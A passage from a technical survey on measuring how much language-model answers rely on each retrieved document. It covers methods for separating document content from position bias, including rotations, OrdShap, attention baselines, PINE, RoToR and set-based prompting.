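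Hill and colleagues fill the same kind of table in their OrdShap method, using random orders and subsets. Each entry is a feature's Shapley value in a given position, averaged over arrangements of the other features. They summarise each row by its mean, which measures the importance of the content, and by the slope of a straight line fitted to its scores, which measures the effect of position. They tested this on 200 artificial sequences containing seven kinds of token with known content and position effects. OrdShap separated the two effects for all seven kinds, while the ordinary attribution methods mixed them. The slope can miss a U-shaped position effect, though. A document that scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 in three slots has a slope of zero, so an investigator should look at the whole row.

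Running every order is practical only for a few documents. The table gives the number of forward passes needed to compute Shapley values, using every subset for up to five documents and ten subsets per document for longer lists.

| Documents | Passes per order | One set of rotations | Three shuffled sets | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 24 | Not needed | 48 |
| 5 | 32 | 160 | 480 | 3,840 |
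| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 363 million |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 4.9 × 10²⁰ |

Randl and colleagues needed an average of 27.7 seconds to generate and explain an answer from ten documents. At that speed, ten rotations would take less than five minutes, while all 3.6 million orders would take more than three years. Computing attributions with fewer model calls would also reduce the time needed for each order. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls are needed to approximate every leave-one-out score at once.

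An auditor with thousands of similar prompts could rotate only a sample of them, estimate the average slot effect, and subtract it from the scores for the rest. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) similarly estimates a model's preference for each option letter from a few questions and uses it to correct the model's answers to the others. The estimates were stable when based on 2% to 20% of the questions. Slot effects in document prompts may be less stable because they vary with the prompt's length and the kind of distractor. The sample should therefore resemble the prompts to be corrected.

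### Scoring the original answer or letting it change

Reordering the documents may change what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues ran every order of five documents and got several different answers to some questions. If the investigator lets the answer change, the attribution scores may be for "1932" in one order and "1947" in another, and averaging them would combine support for two incompatible dates.

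Keeping the original answer makes the scores comparable, as it does in ablation. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) likewise forces the model to follow the original response when scoring changed prompts. But in some orders, the scores then explain a sentence that the model would not have written.

The investigator should therefore use the original answer for the split and separately record what the model writes freely in each order. If seven of ten orders still produce "1932", the average describes support for an answer the model usually gives. If only the original order does, the average mostly describes prompts in which the model gave another answer, and the original scores should get more weight. For reasoning models, the investigator should keep only the final answer fixed, as in ablation.

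The answer's probability in the original order can help decide which prompts to check first. Ok and colleagues found that answers changed mostly on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. In a pair of questions where only one answer changed, that question had the smaller gap between the two probabilities about 85% of the time for a typical model and benchmark. An answer with a large gap is less likely to change, but the documents' shares of the credit can still change, as they did in the worked example.

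### Rotations as a substitute for all orders

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling for Bridging Retrieval and Augmented Generation*, were early to argue that rotations can be used in place of all orders of retrieved passages. To improve answers, their method estimates how useful each passage is apart from its position, then puts the most useful first.

For each order i, they computed a single number, sᵢ, which measures how probable the model finds the passages in that order followed by the question. They then looked for the usefulness values u and slot weights a that best fit

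sᵢ ≈ a₁ × u(passage in slot 1) + … + a_N × u(passage in slot N).

The slot weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. With N passages there are 2N unknowns, so the researchers used 3N random orders to have enough equations.

With Llama 3 8B, the method raised a word-overlap score on web search questions to 44.3, from 37.8 with passages in search order. On questions that need two passages, it raised the share of exactly correct answers to 55.7%, from 48.5% with passages in random order. A majority vote over 30 random orders reached only 38.5 on the web search questions and 51.7% on the two-passage questions. The estimated slot weights fell steadily from the first passage to the last. Cuconasu and colleagues later found no significant gain from clever orderings in almost all of their tests, but they ordered passages by search rank rather than estimated usefulness.

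To reduce the number of runs, the researchers grouped all possible orders by their first passage. They found that the model's probabilities for the first token of its response were closer, on average, for two orders from the same group than for two orders from different groups. They concluded that one order could represent each group. A set of rotations contains exactly one order starting with each passage, so it covers every group with N runs.

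This argument depends on the first passage having the most influence. In a model with a strong recency bias, orders with the same last passage might give more similar results than orders with the same first passage. Rotations would still include one order from each of those groups, but the arrangement of the other passages could matter more than the study suggests. Similar probabilities for the first token also don't guarantee similar attribution scores.

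Rotations cost the method much of its benefit. With Phi-3 7B on a harder set of questions, the score was 49.3 in random order, 59.2 with the full method and 53.4 with rotations, so rotations kept about 42% of the gain. Shortening the passage lists as well brought the score to 54.4 and cut the cost by more than 90%. (The paper also reports 59.23 for Llama 3 8B on the same collection, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.)

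One likely reason for the loss is that N rotations give only N equations for 2N unknowns. Attribution doesn't have this problem, because each run gives a score for every document. With three documents, three rotations give nine scores, enough to estimate the overall mean, two independent document parts and two independent slot parts. The study is therefore better evidence about the similarity of orders than about how well rotations work for attribution.

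### Finding the smallest reordering that changes the answer

An auditor may want to know how easily the original answer would have changed, which an average doesn't show. *RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that searches for the smallest reordering of the documents that changes the model's answer.

The tool measures similarity with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of documents:

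tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / number of pairs.

Tau ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite orders. Three documents form three pairs. Changing ABC to BAC reverses one pair, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Changing it to CAB reverses two pairs, so tau is −0.33. RAGE tests orders with higher tau first, so it tries BAC and ACB before the rotations BCA and CAB. It stops when the answer changes or it reaches a set number of runs.

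The researchers asked Llama 2 7B which of three tennis players was the best and gave it documents that ranked them by different measures. The model answered "Roger Federer", using a table of match wins in slot 1, but answered "Novak Djokovic" when the table moved to slot 2. In another example, the model correctly named the 2023 US Open champion from the last document, but named the 2022 champion when that document moved towards the middle. These two examples come from one older model and don't show how often such changes happen.

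If a small reordering changes the answer, the answer was fragile, but the change doesn't measure how much the model relied on any document. The search also has to compare orders that are equally close to the original. Ten documents have nine possible swaps of neighbours, each with a tau of 0.96, so the share of those swaps that change the answer is more informative than the first such swap found. If the model's output varies between identical runs, the auditor should repeat both orders before attributing the change to the swap.

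### The objection that nobody ran these prompts

An average over document orders includes prompts that the user never ran. If the user's prompt had the order BCA, the model relied most on B, so an auditor who named A because of its higher average would be wrong about the answer the user received.

Reordering can also change what the documents mean together. Hill and colleagues describe a game in which players draw items from a pile, and a hat is worth three points only if it comes after a bag. Someone who draws three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves, in that order, scores nothing, and ordinary Shapley values give every item zero. Averaging over all orders gives the hats and the bag positive scores. Those scores correctly reflect the items' potential, but the hats contributed nothing in the actual draw. Reordering emails in a thread or successive versions of a law could cause the same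 problem.

Ordinary search results are different, because their order usually isn't meant to affect the answer. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) treats retrieved documents as an unordered set for this reason. A small change to the retriever could have swapped two results, so the system could easily have produced many of the other orders. The objection that the user never ran the reordered prompts also applies to ablation and Shapley values, which use prompts with missing documents. It limits what we can conclude from an average over orders, but it isn't a reason to reject reordering.

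The score from the original order therefore suits an audit of one answer, and the average suits decisions about a whole collection. An investigator explaining why a document scored high should report both scores. For order BCA, the investigator could report that B scored 0.45 in the user's prompt and 0.30 on average, and that being in slot 1 accounts for the difference.

The investigator can leave out orders that make no sense. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for the order in which contributors join a Shapley calculation, averaging only over orders that respect known precedence. If A must come before B in a prompt, the possible orders are ABC, ACB and CAB. A is then never last and B is never first, so plain averages would favour A in a model with primacy bias. Estimating document and slot effects jointly by regression corrects for this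 as long as the effects are roughly additive.

### Checking whether the slot part comes from the model

Reordering can separate the document part of a score from the slot part, but it can't show what causes the slot part. Two explanations would produce exactly the scores in the worked example. The model may rely 0.15 more than average on whatever is in slot 1. Or it may rely on A, B and C by 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15 in every slot, while the attribution method adds 0.15 in slot 1 and subtracts 0.10 in slot 2 and 0.05 in slot 3. Testing more orders would give a more precise measurement of the same pattern, but it wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

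To distinguish the two, the investigator needs a separate measure of the documents' influence. In each rotation, they replace one document's content with neutral text of the same length, leave everything else in place, and record how far the original answer's probability falls. This gives a second table of documents and slots, which they split in the same way. The next table shows invented results for two cases.

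| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot part of the attribution scores | +0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Slot part of the measured falls, if the model is the cause | +0.14 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Slot part of the measured falls, if the method is the cause | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

If the slot effect in the measured drops is about half that in the attribution scores, the model and the method probably both contribute. For ten documents, the check takes 110 forward passes, about a tenth of what the Shapley values would take. Attention and gradient scores have different units, so the investigator should first divide each table by its overall mean.

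The check can fail when several documents contain the answer, because replacing any one of them may change little in any slot, even if the model strongly favours slot 1. To deal with this, the investigator can replace all the other documents that give the date and measure what the remaining one adds in each slot, or plant a false date in one document at a time.

The check also adds nothing if the attribution method is leave-one-out ablation with the same replacement text, because the two tables would be identical. Using a different kind of replacement text would at least show whether the original text is responsible for the results.

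Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, made a looser comparison of this kind. They gave models 2,000 short texts, each with one of two labels, and asked which label was more common. The correct label applied to 55% of the texts. They grouped the texts by label in several arrangements, shuffled them 50 times within each arrangement, and averaged gradient-based scores by position.

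Qwen3-4B's scores were highest near the start. The model was right every time when the majority texts came first, and almost never when they were in the middle or at the end. Two Gemma 4 models had their highest scores near the end, and they did better with the majority texts at the end than in the middle. This agreement between scores and accuracy suggests that the scores partly reflect real position effects in the models. But the researchers moved blocks of hundreds of texts, so accuracy can't confirm smaller features of the profiles, such as Qwen3-4B's narrow peak near the thousandth text. They describe the profiles as descriptive rather than causal evidence. Replacing the texts around that peak and measuring the change in the output would show whether the model used them more.

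## Separating document from position without reordering the prompt

Rotating the documents works only if the prompt makes sense in every order, which an email thread doesn't. It also multiplies the number of runs by the number of documents, which may take too much compute for a long prompt. An investigator can instead estimate the score that a document with no relevant content would get in each slot and subtract it, or change the model so that it can't use the order of the documents. Only the first alternative suits an email thread, because the second discards the meaning of the order along with the bias.

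### Subtracting the attention that a dummy document receives

In 2024, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, corrected attention scores with a dummy document. They worked mainly with Vicuna-7B and prompts of 20 documents. Attention was highest for the first and last documents, even after they shuffled the order. They assumed that

attention(document, slot) = relevance(document) + bias(slot) + noise.

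They estimated the bias by putting the same dummy document in each slot and recording the attention it received. The dummy's relevance is constant, so differences between slots come from the bias. Subtracting the dummy's attention from that of the real document in the same slot leaves the real document's relevance minus a constant. The constant is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The next table uses invented attention scores for the bridge prompt, with the hotel list first.

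| Slot and document | Attention | Dummy's attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, hotel list | 32 | 31 | 1 |
| 2, newspaper article | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| 3, engineer's report | 24 | 16 | 8 |

Raw attention puts the hotel list first, and the corrected scores put it last.

The researchers tested two consequences of their assumption on 100 questions. If one document receives more attention in slot 1 than in slot 10, other documents should too, and this held in 83% of comparisons. If one document receives more attention than another in one slot, it should in every slot, and this held in 72%. Chance would give 50% in both tests, so the assumption is a fair approximation with many exceptions.

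When the gold document was in the middle of 20, raw attention ranked it in the top three in 20.5% of cases, barely above the 15% expected by chance. Corrected attention did so in 68.3%. The model's attention therefore contained information about relevance that the position bias had hidden.

Hsieh and colleagues then rescaled the attention in the upper half of the model's layers to match the corrected scores. Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model, question set, prompt length and gold slot. With 20 documents, Vicuna's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 56.2% when the gold document was in slot 10, but fell from 71.9% to 66.4% when it was in slot 1. The accuracy gap between the best and worst of the three slots tested shrank from 24.6 to 14.7 points, so a substantial position effect remained.

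For attribution, the corrected score describes a document's content but doesn't suit an audit of a single answer, because the subtraction removes both any real reliance on the document due to its position and any artefact of the attention scores. The corrected score doesn't show how much of each was removed.

### Subtracting the attention under an empty question

The dummy document needs a separate run for every slot. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su, 2024) uses a baseline that needs only one extra run. Its method ranks search results by the attention each document receives from the question's tokens. It then replaces the question with "N/A", measures the attention again, and subtracts the second score from the first.

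The question comes after the documents, so the causal mask makes the model process the documents identically in both measurements. The software can reuse that computation, so the second measurement adds only about 30% to the running time. The documents also stay in their original order, which makes this baseline usable for an email thread.

Each document serves as its own baseline, so the subtraction also removes the attention that titles, names and punctuation attract regardless of the question. With "N/A" as the question, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both gave the most attention to documents at the beginning and end of the prompt. Without the subtraction, Llama's ranking score fell from 76.1 to 71.3 on a collection of scientific claims and from 72.6 to 64.4 on questions that take several documents to answer.

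Subtracting the empty-question score doesn't always remove the effect of position. On a collection about COVID-19, even with this correction, the ranking score was 66.8 with the best search results first and 72.8 with them last. On another collection, the two orders gave 56.8 and 55.9.

The method measures attention from the question, not the answer, so it also needs adapting before it can explain an answer. Scoring the answer "1932" after the question "N/A" would not give a content-free baseline, because the date in the answer may draw attention to the same date in the documents. The question-based scores can still help choose a shortlist of documents to test by ablation. Using fewer attention heads may improve that shortlist. A later paper, *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025), reports that a selected subset of heads ranked documents better than all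 the heads together.

### When subtraction leaves the bias in place

Both baselines rely on position adding a fixed amount to a document's score. Position may instead multiply the score, so that a favoured slot helps a relevant document more than an irrelevant one. In the next example, also invented, the dummy has relevance 1 and the three slots have weights 3, 1 and 1.5.

| Slot and document | Relevance | Score | Dummy's score | After subtraction | After division |
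|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, engineer's report | 8 | 24 | 3 | 21 | 8 |
| 2, newspaper article | 12 | 12 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 3, hotel list | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The article is the most relevant document, but subtracting the dummy's score still gives the report nearly twice the article's score. If r is a document's relevance, d is the dummy's relevance and w is the slot weight, subtraction leaves w × (r − d), which still depends on the slot weight. Dividing by the dummy's score instead cancels w and recovers the correct ranking.

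Dividing by the dummy's score fails in turn if position adds to the score. Suppose the slots add 30 and 10, as in the first example, with the article (relevance 15) in slot 1 and the report (relevance 9) in slot 2. Their scores are 45 and 19, and the dummy's are 31 and 11. Division gives 1.45 for the article and 1.73 for the report, which wrongly ranks the report higher.

The problem is worse for ablation scores, because removing an irrelevant document often changes nothing. If a dummy document scores zero in every slot, subtracting its score removes none of the slot effect, and dividing by its score is impossible. A content-free baseline is therefore mainly useful for attention and gradient scores, which are rarely zero even for irrelevant text.

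Softmax gives some reason to expect positional bias to multiply attention weights. It exponentiates each raw score and divides by the total, so a fixed bonus added to a token's raw score multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens. But the average over many heads and layers may not follow the same rule, so the form of the bias has to be measured.

Hsieh and colleagues tested whether position adds to a document's attention or multiplies it, but couldn't tell which. They measured the difference in attention between two documents, each placed in turn in the same slot, and computed its rank correlation with the difference between the same documents in another slot. The correlation was 0.76 for ordinary attention, which fits addition, and 0.75 for its logarithm, which fits multiplication. A more direct check would put two documents of different relevance in each of two slots and record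 all four scores. The difference between the documents' scores would be the same in both slots if position adds, and the ratio would be the same if it multiplies. An investigator who can't reorder the prompt under audit could run this check on similar prompts whose order has no meaning.

*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests both subtracting and dividing by a baseline that needs no extra runs. An automated research system carried out the study and wrote most of the paper. Each prompt held about 166 documents, only one of them relevant. The method sets aside the documents with the most attention, averages the attention on the rest by region of the prompt, and treats the resulting curve as the position bias. It then moves the documents with the highest corrected scores to the end of the prompt, where the model uses them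 best.

For one Llama 2 model, accuracy was 94.8% with or without the correction, because raw attention had already put the gold document almost at the end. For a second model with a strong recency bias, the correction raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.8%. Sorting by raw attention five times reached 70.7%, so the correction closed only 37% of the gap between 47.2% and 70.7%. The best settings, subtraction for the first model and division for the second, were chosen on the test questions themselves, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. This baseline also suits few search prompts, because the curve must be estimated from a majority of irrelevant documents, and there is none when all ten documents match the question.

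### How PINE removes the effect of order

The second approach changes the model's computation. Wang and colleagues' method, PINE (position-invariant inference), needs no training and works in five steps.

1. Let every document attend to every other document, in both directions. Within a document, each token still attends only to earlier ones, so word order keeps its meaning.
2. For each document, compute its attention to the others without position encodings, and correct for their lengths. The results are importance scores.
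3. While processing a document, treat it as the last one and arrange the others by importance, with the most important nearest to it.
4. For each token of the question and answer, arrange all the documents by importance to that token in the same way.
5. Repeat this in every layer and attention head.

Suppose that, for a token in the bridge question, the article has an importance of 0.5, the report 0.3 and the hotel list 0.1. PINE assigns them positions as if the prompt contained the hotel list, then the report, then the article. None of the steps uses the original order, so it can't affect the output. The model still uses positions internally, but the content determines them.

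With Llama-3-70B and ten documents, PINE's accuracy was 1.2 points above the unchanged model's average across positions of the gold document. With 20 documents, it was 2.0 points below. The unchanged model did better than PINE when the gold document was in one of the model's favoured positions, and worse when it wasn't. The researchers' unoptimised code for PINE took about eight times as long as normal with 20 documents, and about twice as long when the model compared two answers.

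The guarantee also depends on exact arithmetic. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found in *RoToR* that PINE's importance scores are often too close for standard 16-bit numbers to distinguish. With 30 documents, only 17.3 scores were unique on average. When scores tie, the original order can determine the arrangement, so the output may depend on it again.

Their own method, RoToR, avoids most ties by sorting the documents once, for example alphabetically. It then rotates the sorted list so that each document takes a turn in last place. With 30 documents, RoToR took 43% less time than PINE. The researchers also removed the document numbers from the prompt, because a label like "Document 1" would expose any of these models to the original order.

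### How set-based prompting removes the effect of order

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler method called set-based prompting. Documents can't attend to each other, and their position numbers all start at the same point. If a 20-token instruction comes before documents of 100, 80 and 60 tokens, each document starts at position 21. The question starts at 121, after the longest document, and can attend to the instruction and every document. The method uses slightly less computation than usual.

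The method did well with short items such as multiple-choice options, where its accuracy mostly fell within the range that the unchanged models showed under different option orders. Documents are longer and more numerous. In a retrieval test with ten documents, results were better when the model read only some of them in parallel, but this brings back part of the order effect.

Yoon and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using the questions and hard distractors from *Lost in the Middle*. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage accuracy across the gold slots they tested.

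| Method | 10 documents | 20 documents | 30 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 50.2–54.7 | 51.0–54.8 | 51.5–55.6 |
| Set-based prompting | 42.5 | 26.3 | 14.1 |
| PINE | 58.6–59.0 | 55.5–56.2 | 53.7–54.8 |
| RoToR, alphabetical | 61.4–61.6 | 59.6–61.4 | 59.0–59.5 |

Document order did not affect the results of set-based prompting, but with 30 documents the method answered only about one question in seven correctly. The unfamiliar input and the missing attention between documents probably both contribute to this low accuracy. PINE and RoToR improved the model's accuracy, but small differences between slots remained. With RoToR, the difference reached 1.8 points with 20 documents, even though the paper reports no ties for it. An investigator should therefore test whether the output stays the same in a few different orders before relying on a method's guarantee that order has no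 effect.

Training can help a model handle the altered input. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy, 2025) improved the accuracy of set-based prompting on multiple-choice questions by including such prompts in training. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) trained five small models with a similar mask and shared positions, and they matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary models given options in random order. The models had to run at higher numerical precision because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Neither result shows how a model trained this way would perform with 20 documents.

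*Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (2026) makes a milder change, rescaling the position encodings by a different factor in each layer. Once a search over a few hundred examples has found the factors, the method takes a single ordinary run. It evens out the model's attention but leaves the causal mask in place, so the output can still depend on document order.

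### Using an order-indifferent model as a control

If a model's output can't depend on document order, the model relies on a document equally in every slot. A faithful attribution method must then give the document the same score in every slot, so any difference between slots comes from the method. This conclusion is inferred from how the models work, since the studies of PINE, set-based prompting and RoToR measured accuracy and did not test attribution methods.

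A simple version of the test needs only a prompt filled with identical copies of the hotel list. Under set-based prompting, the model must rely on all the copies equally, so unequal scores are an artefact, and the investigator doesn't have to replace the copies one at a time to establish this. PINE and RoToR are unsuitable for this test because identical documents tie. The original order of the copies would then decide their internal positions, and the model could actually rely on some more than others.

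The test can expose faults in some attribution methods, but passing it doesn't show that a method is free of positional bias. Under set-based prompting, moving a document changes none of the values the model computes for its tokens. The document's attention weights and gradients move with it, so scores based on either will pass. Those scores may still favour certain slots in the ordinary model, which uses the usual causal mask and position encodings. The test is better at finding artefacts that arise outside the model, for example in a tool that cuts off long prompts, groups neighbouring tokens, or estimates the scores with a second, ordinary model.

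An investigator can also use an order-indifferent model to score documents by content, so that one set of scores replaces a full set of rotations. For 20 documents, a PINE run takes about as long as eight ordinary runs, which is still less than 20 rotations. Set-based prompting also simplifies ablation, because deleting a document leaves the others' position numbers unchanged and no placeholder text is needed. However, deleting the longest document changes the question's position numbers.

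The main objection is that the altered model is not the one that wrote the answer. Suppose the article scores 0.60 in the original model and 0.45 under PINE. The 0.15 difference may reflect the article's slot, but it also includes the effects of everything else PINE changed. PINE places important documents nearer to the question, which may increase their influence. RoToR assigns internal positions alphabetically, so a document's first word could raise or lower its score. Set-based prompting prevents the model from using one document to interpret another, which matters if the engineer's report identifies its subject only as "the bridge described in the article".

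The investigator should at least check that the altered model gives the original answer about the same probability as the original model does. If it does, its scores are useful evidence about content. An audit of what the original model relied on still needs the original model's scores. These altered models are unsuitable for prompts whose order carries meaning.

### Telling the model where to look

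A prompt instruction would be the easiest control to apply, and the only one in this section available for closed models. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2024), in *Attention Instruction*, tested this approach on five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, giving them three or nine documents. They added two sentences to the prompt, one to tell the model that the answer was in the beginning, midsection or tail of the search results, and one to tell it to use that part as its main reference.

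Telling a model to look in the midsection had little effect and didn't reliably help when the gold document was there. Instructions that named a document by number worked much better. Llama-2-chat gained 4 to 10 points when the number was right, but lost up to 25 when the gold document came first and the instruction named another one. Words such as "midsection" also worked once the researchers printed them as labels in front of the documents. The models apparently couldn't tell which documents were in the middle without a label to match.

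Larger models may follow such instructions better. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) asked models to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A to D. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini-3-Pro showed almost no position bias on two of the tasks, while smaller models still struggled. However, spreading answers over four letters is a different skill from reading 20 documents evenly.

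Even an effective instruction would be a poor control for attribution, because the investigator would have to know the right document in advance, and naming it changes the reliance the investigator wants to measure. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a named document received more attention whether or not it held the answer. An auditor should therefore keep any such instruction already in the user's prompt but not add one.

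The table compares the controls for a prompt with n documents.

| Control | What it removes | What it assumes | Access needed | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy document | Average attention due to the slot | Position adds to relevance | Attention weights | n extra |
| Empty question | Attention unrelated to the question | Position adds to relevance | Attention weights | 1 extra, about 30% more time |
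| Curve from the same prompt | Average attention in each region | Most documents are irrelevant | Attention weights | None extra |
| PINE | Effect of the original order | Order has no meaning, and no scores tie | The model and its code | 1, at 2 to 8 times the usual time |
| RoToR | Effect of the original order | Order has no meaning, and no texts are identical | The model and its code | 1, faster than PINE |
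| Set-based prompting | Effect of order, and attention between documents | Order has no meaning, and each document makes sense alone | The model and its code | 1, at about the usual time |
| Attention instruction | Nothing reliably | The right document is known | The prompt | 1 |
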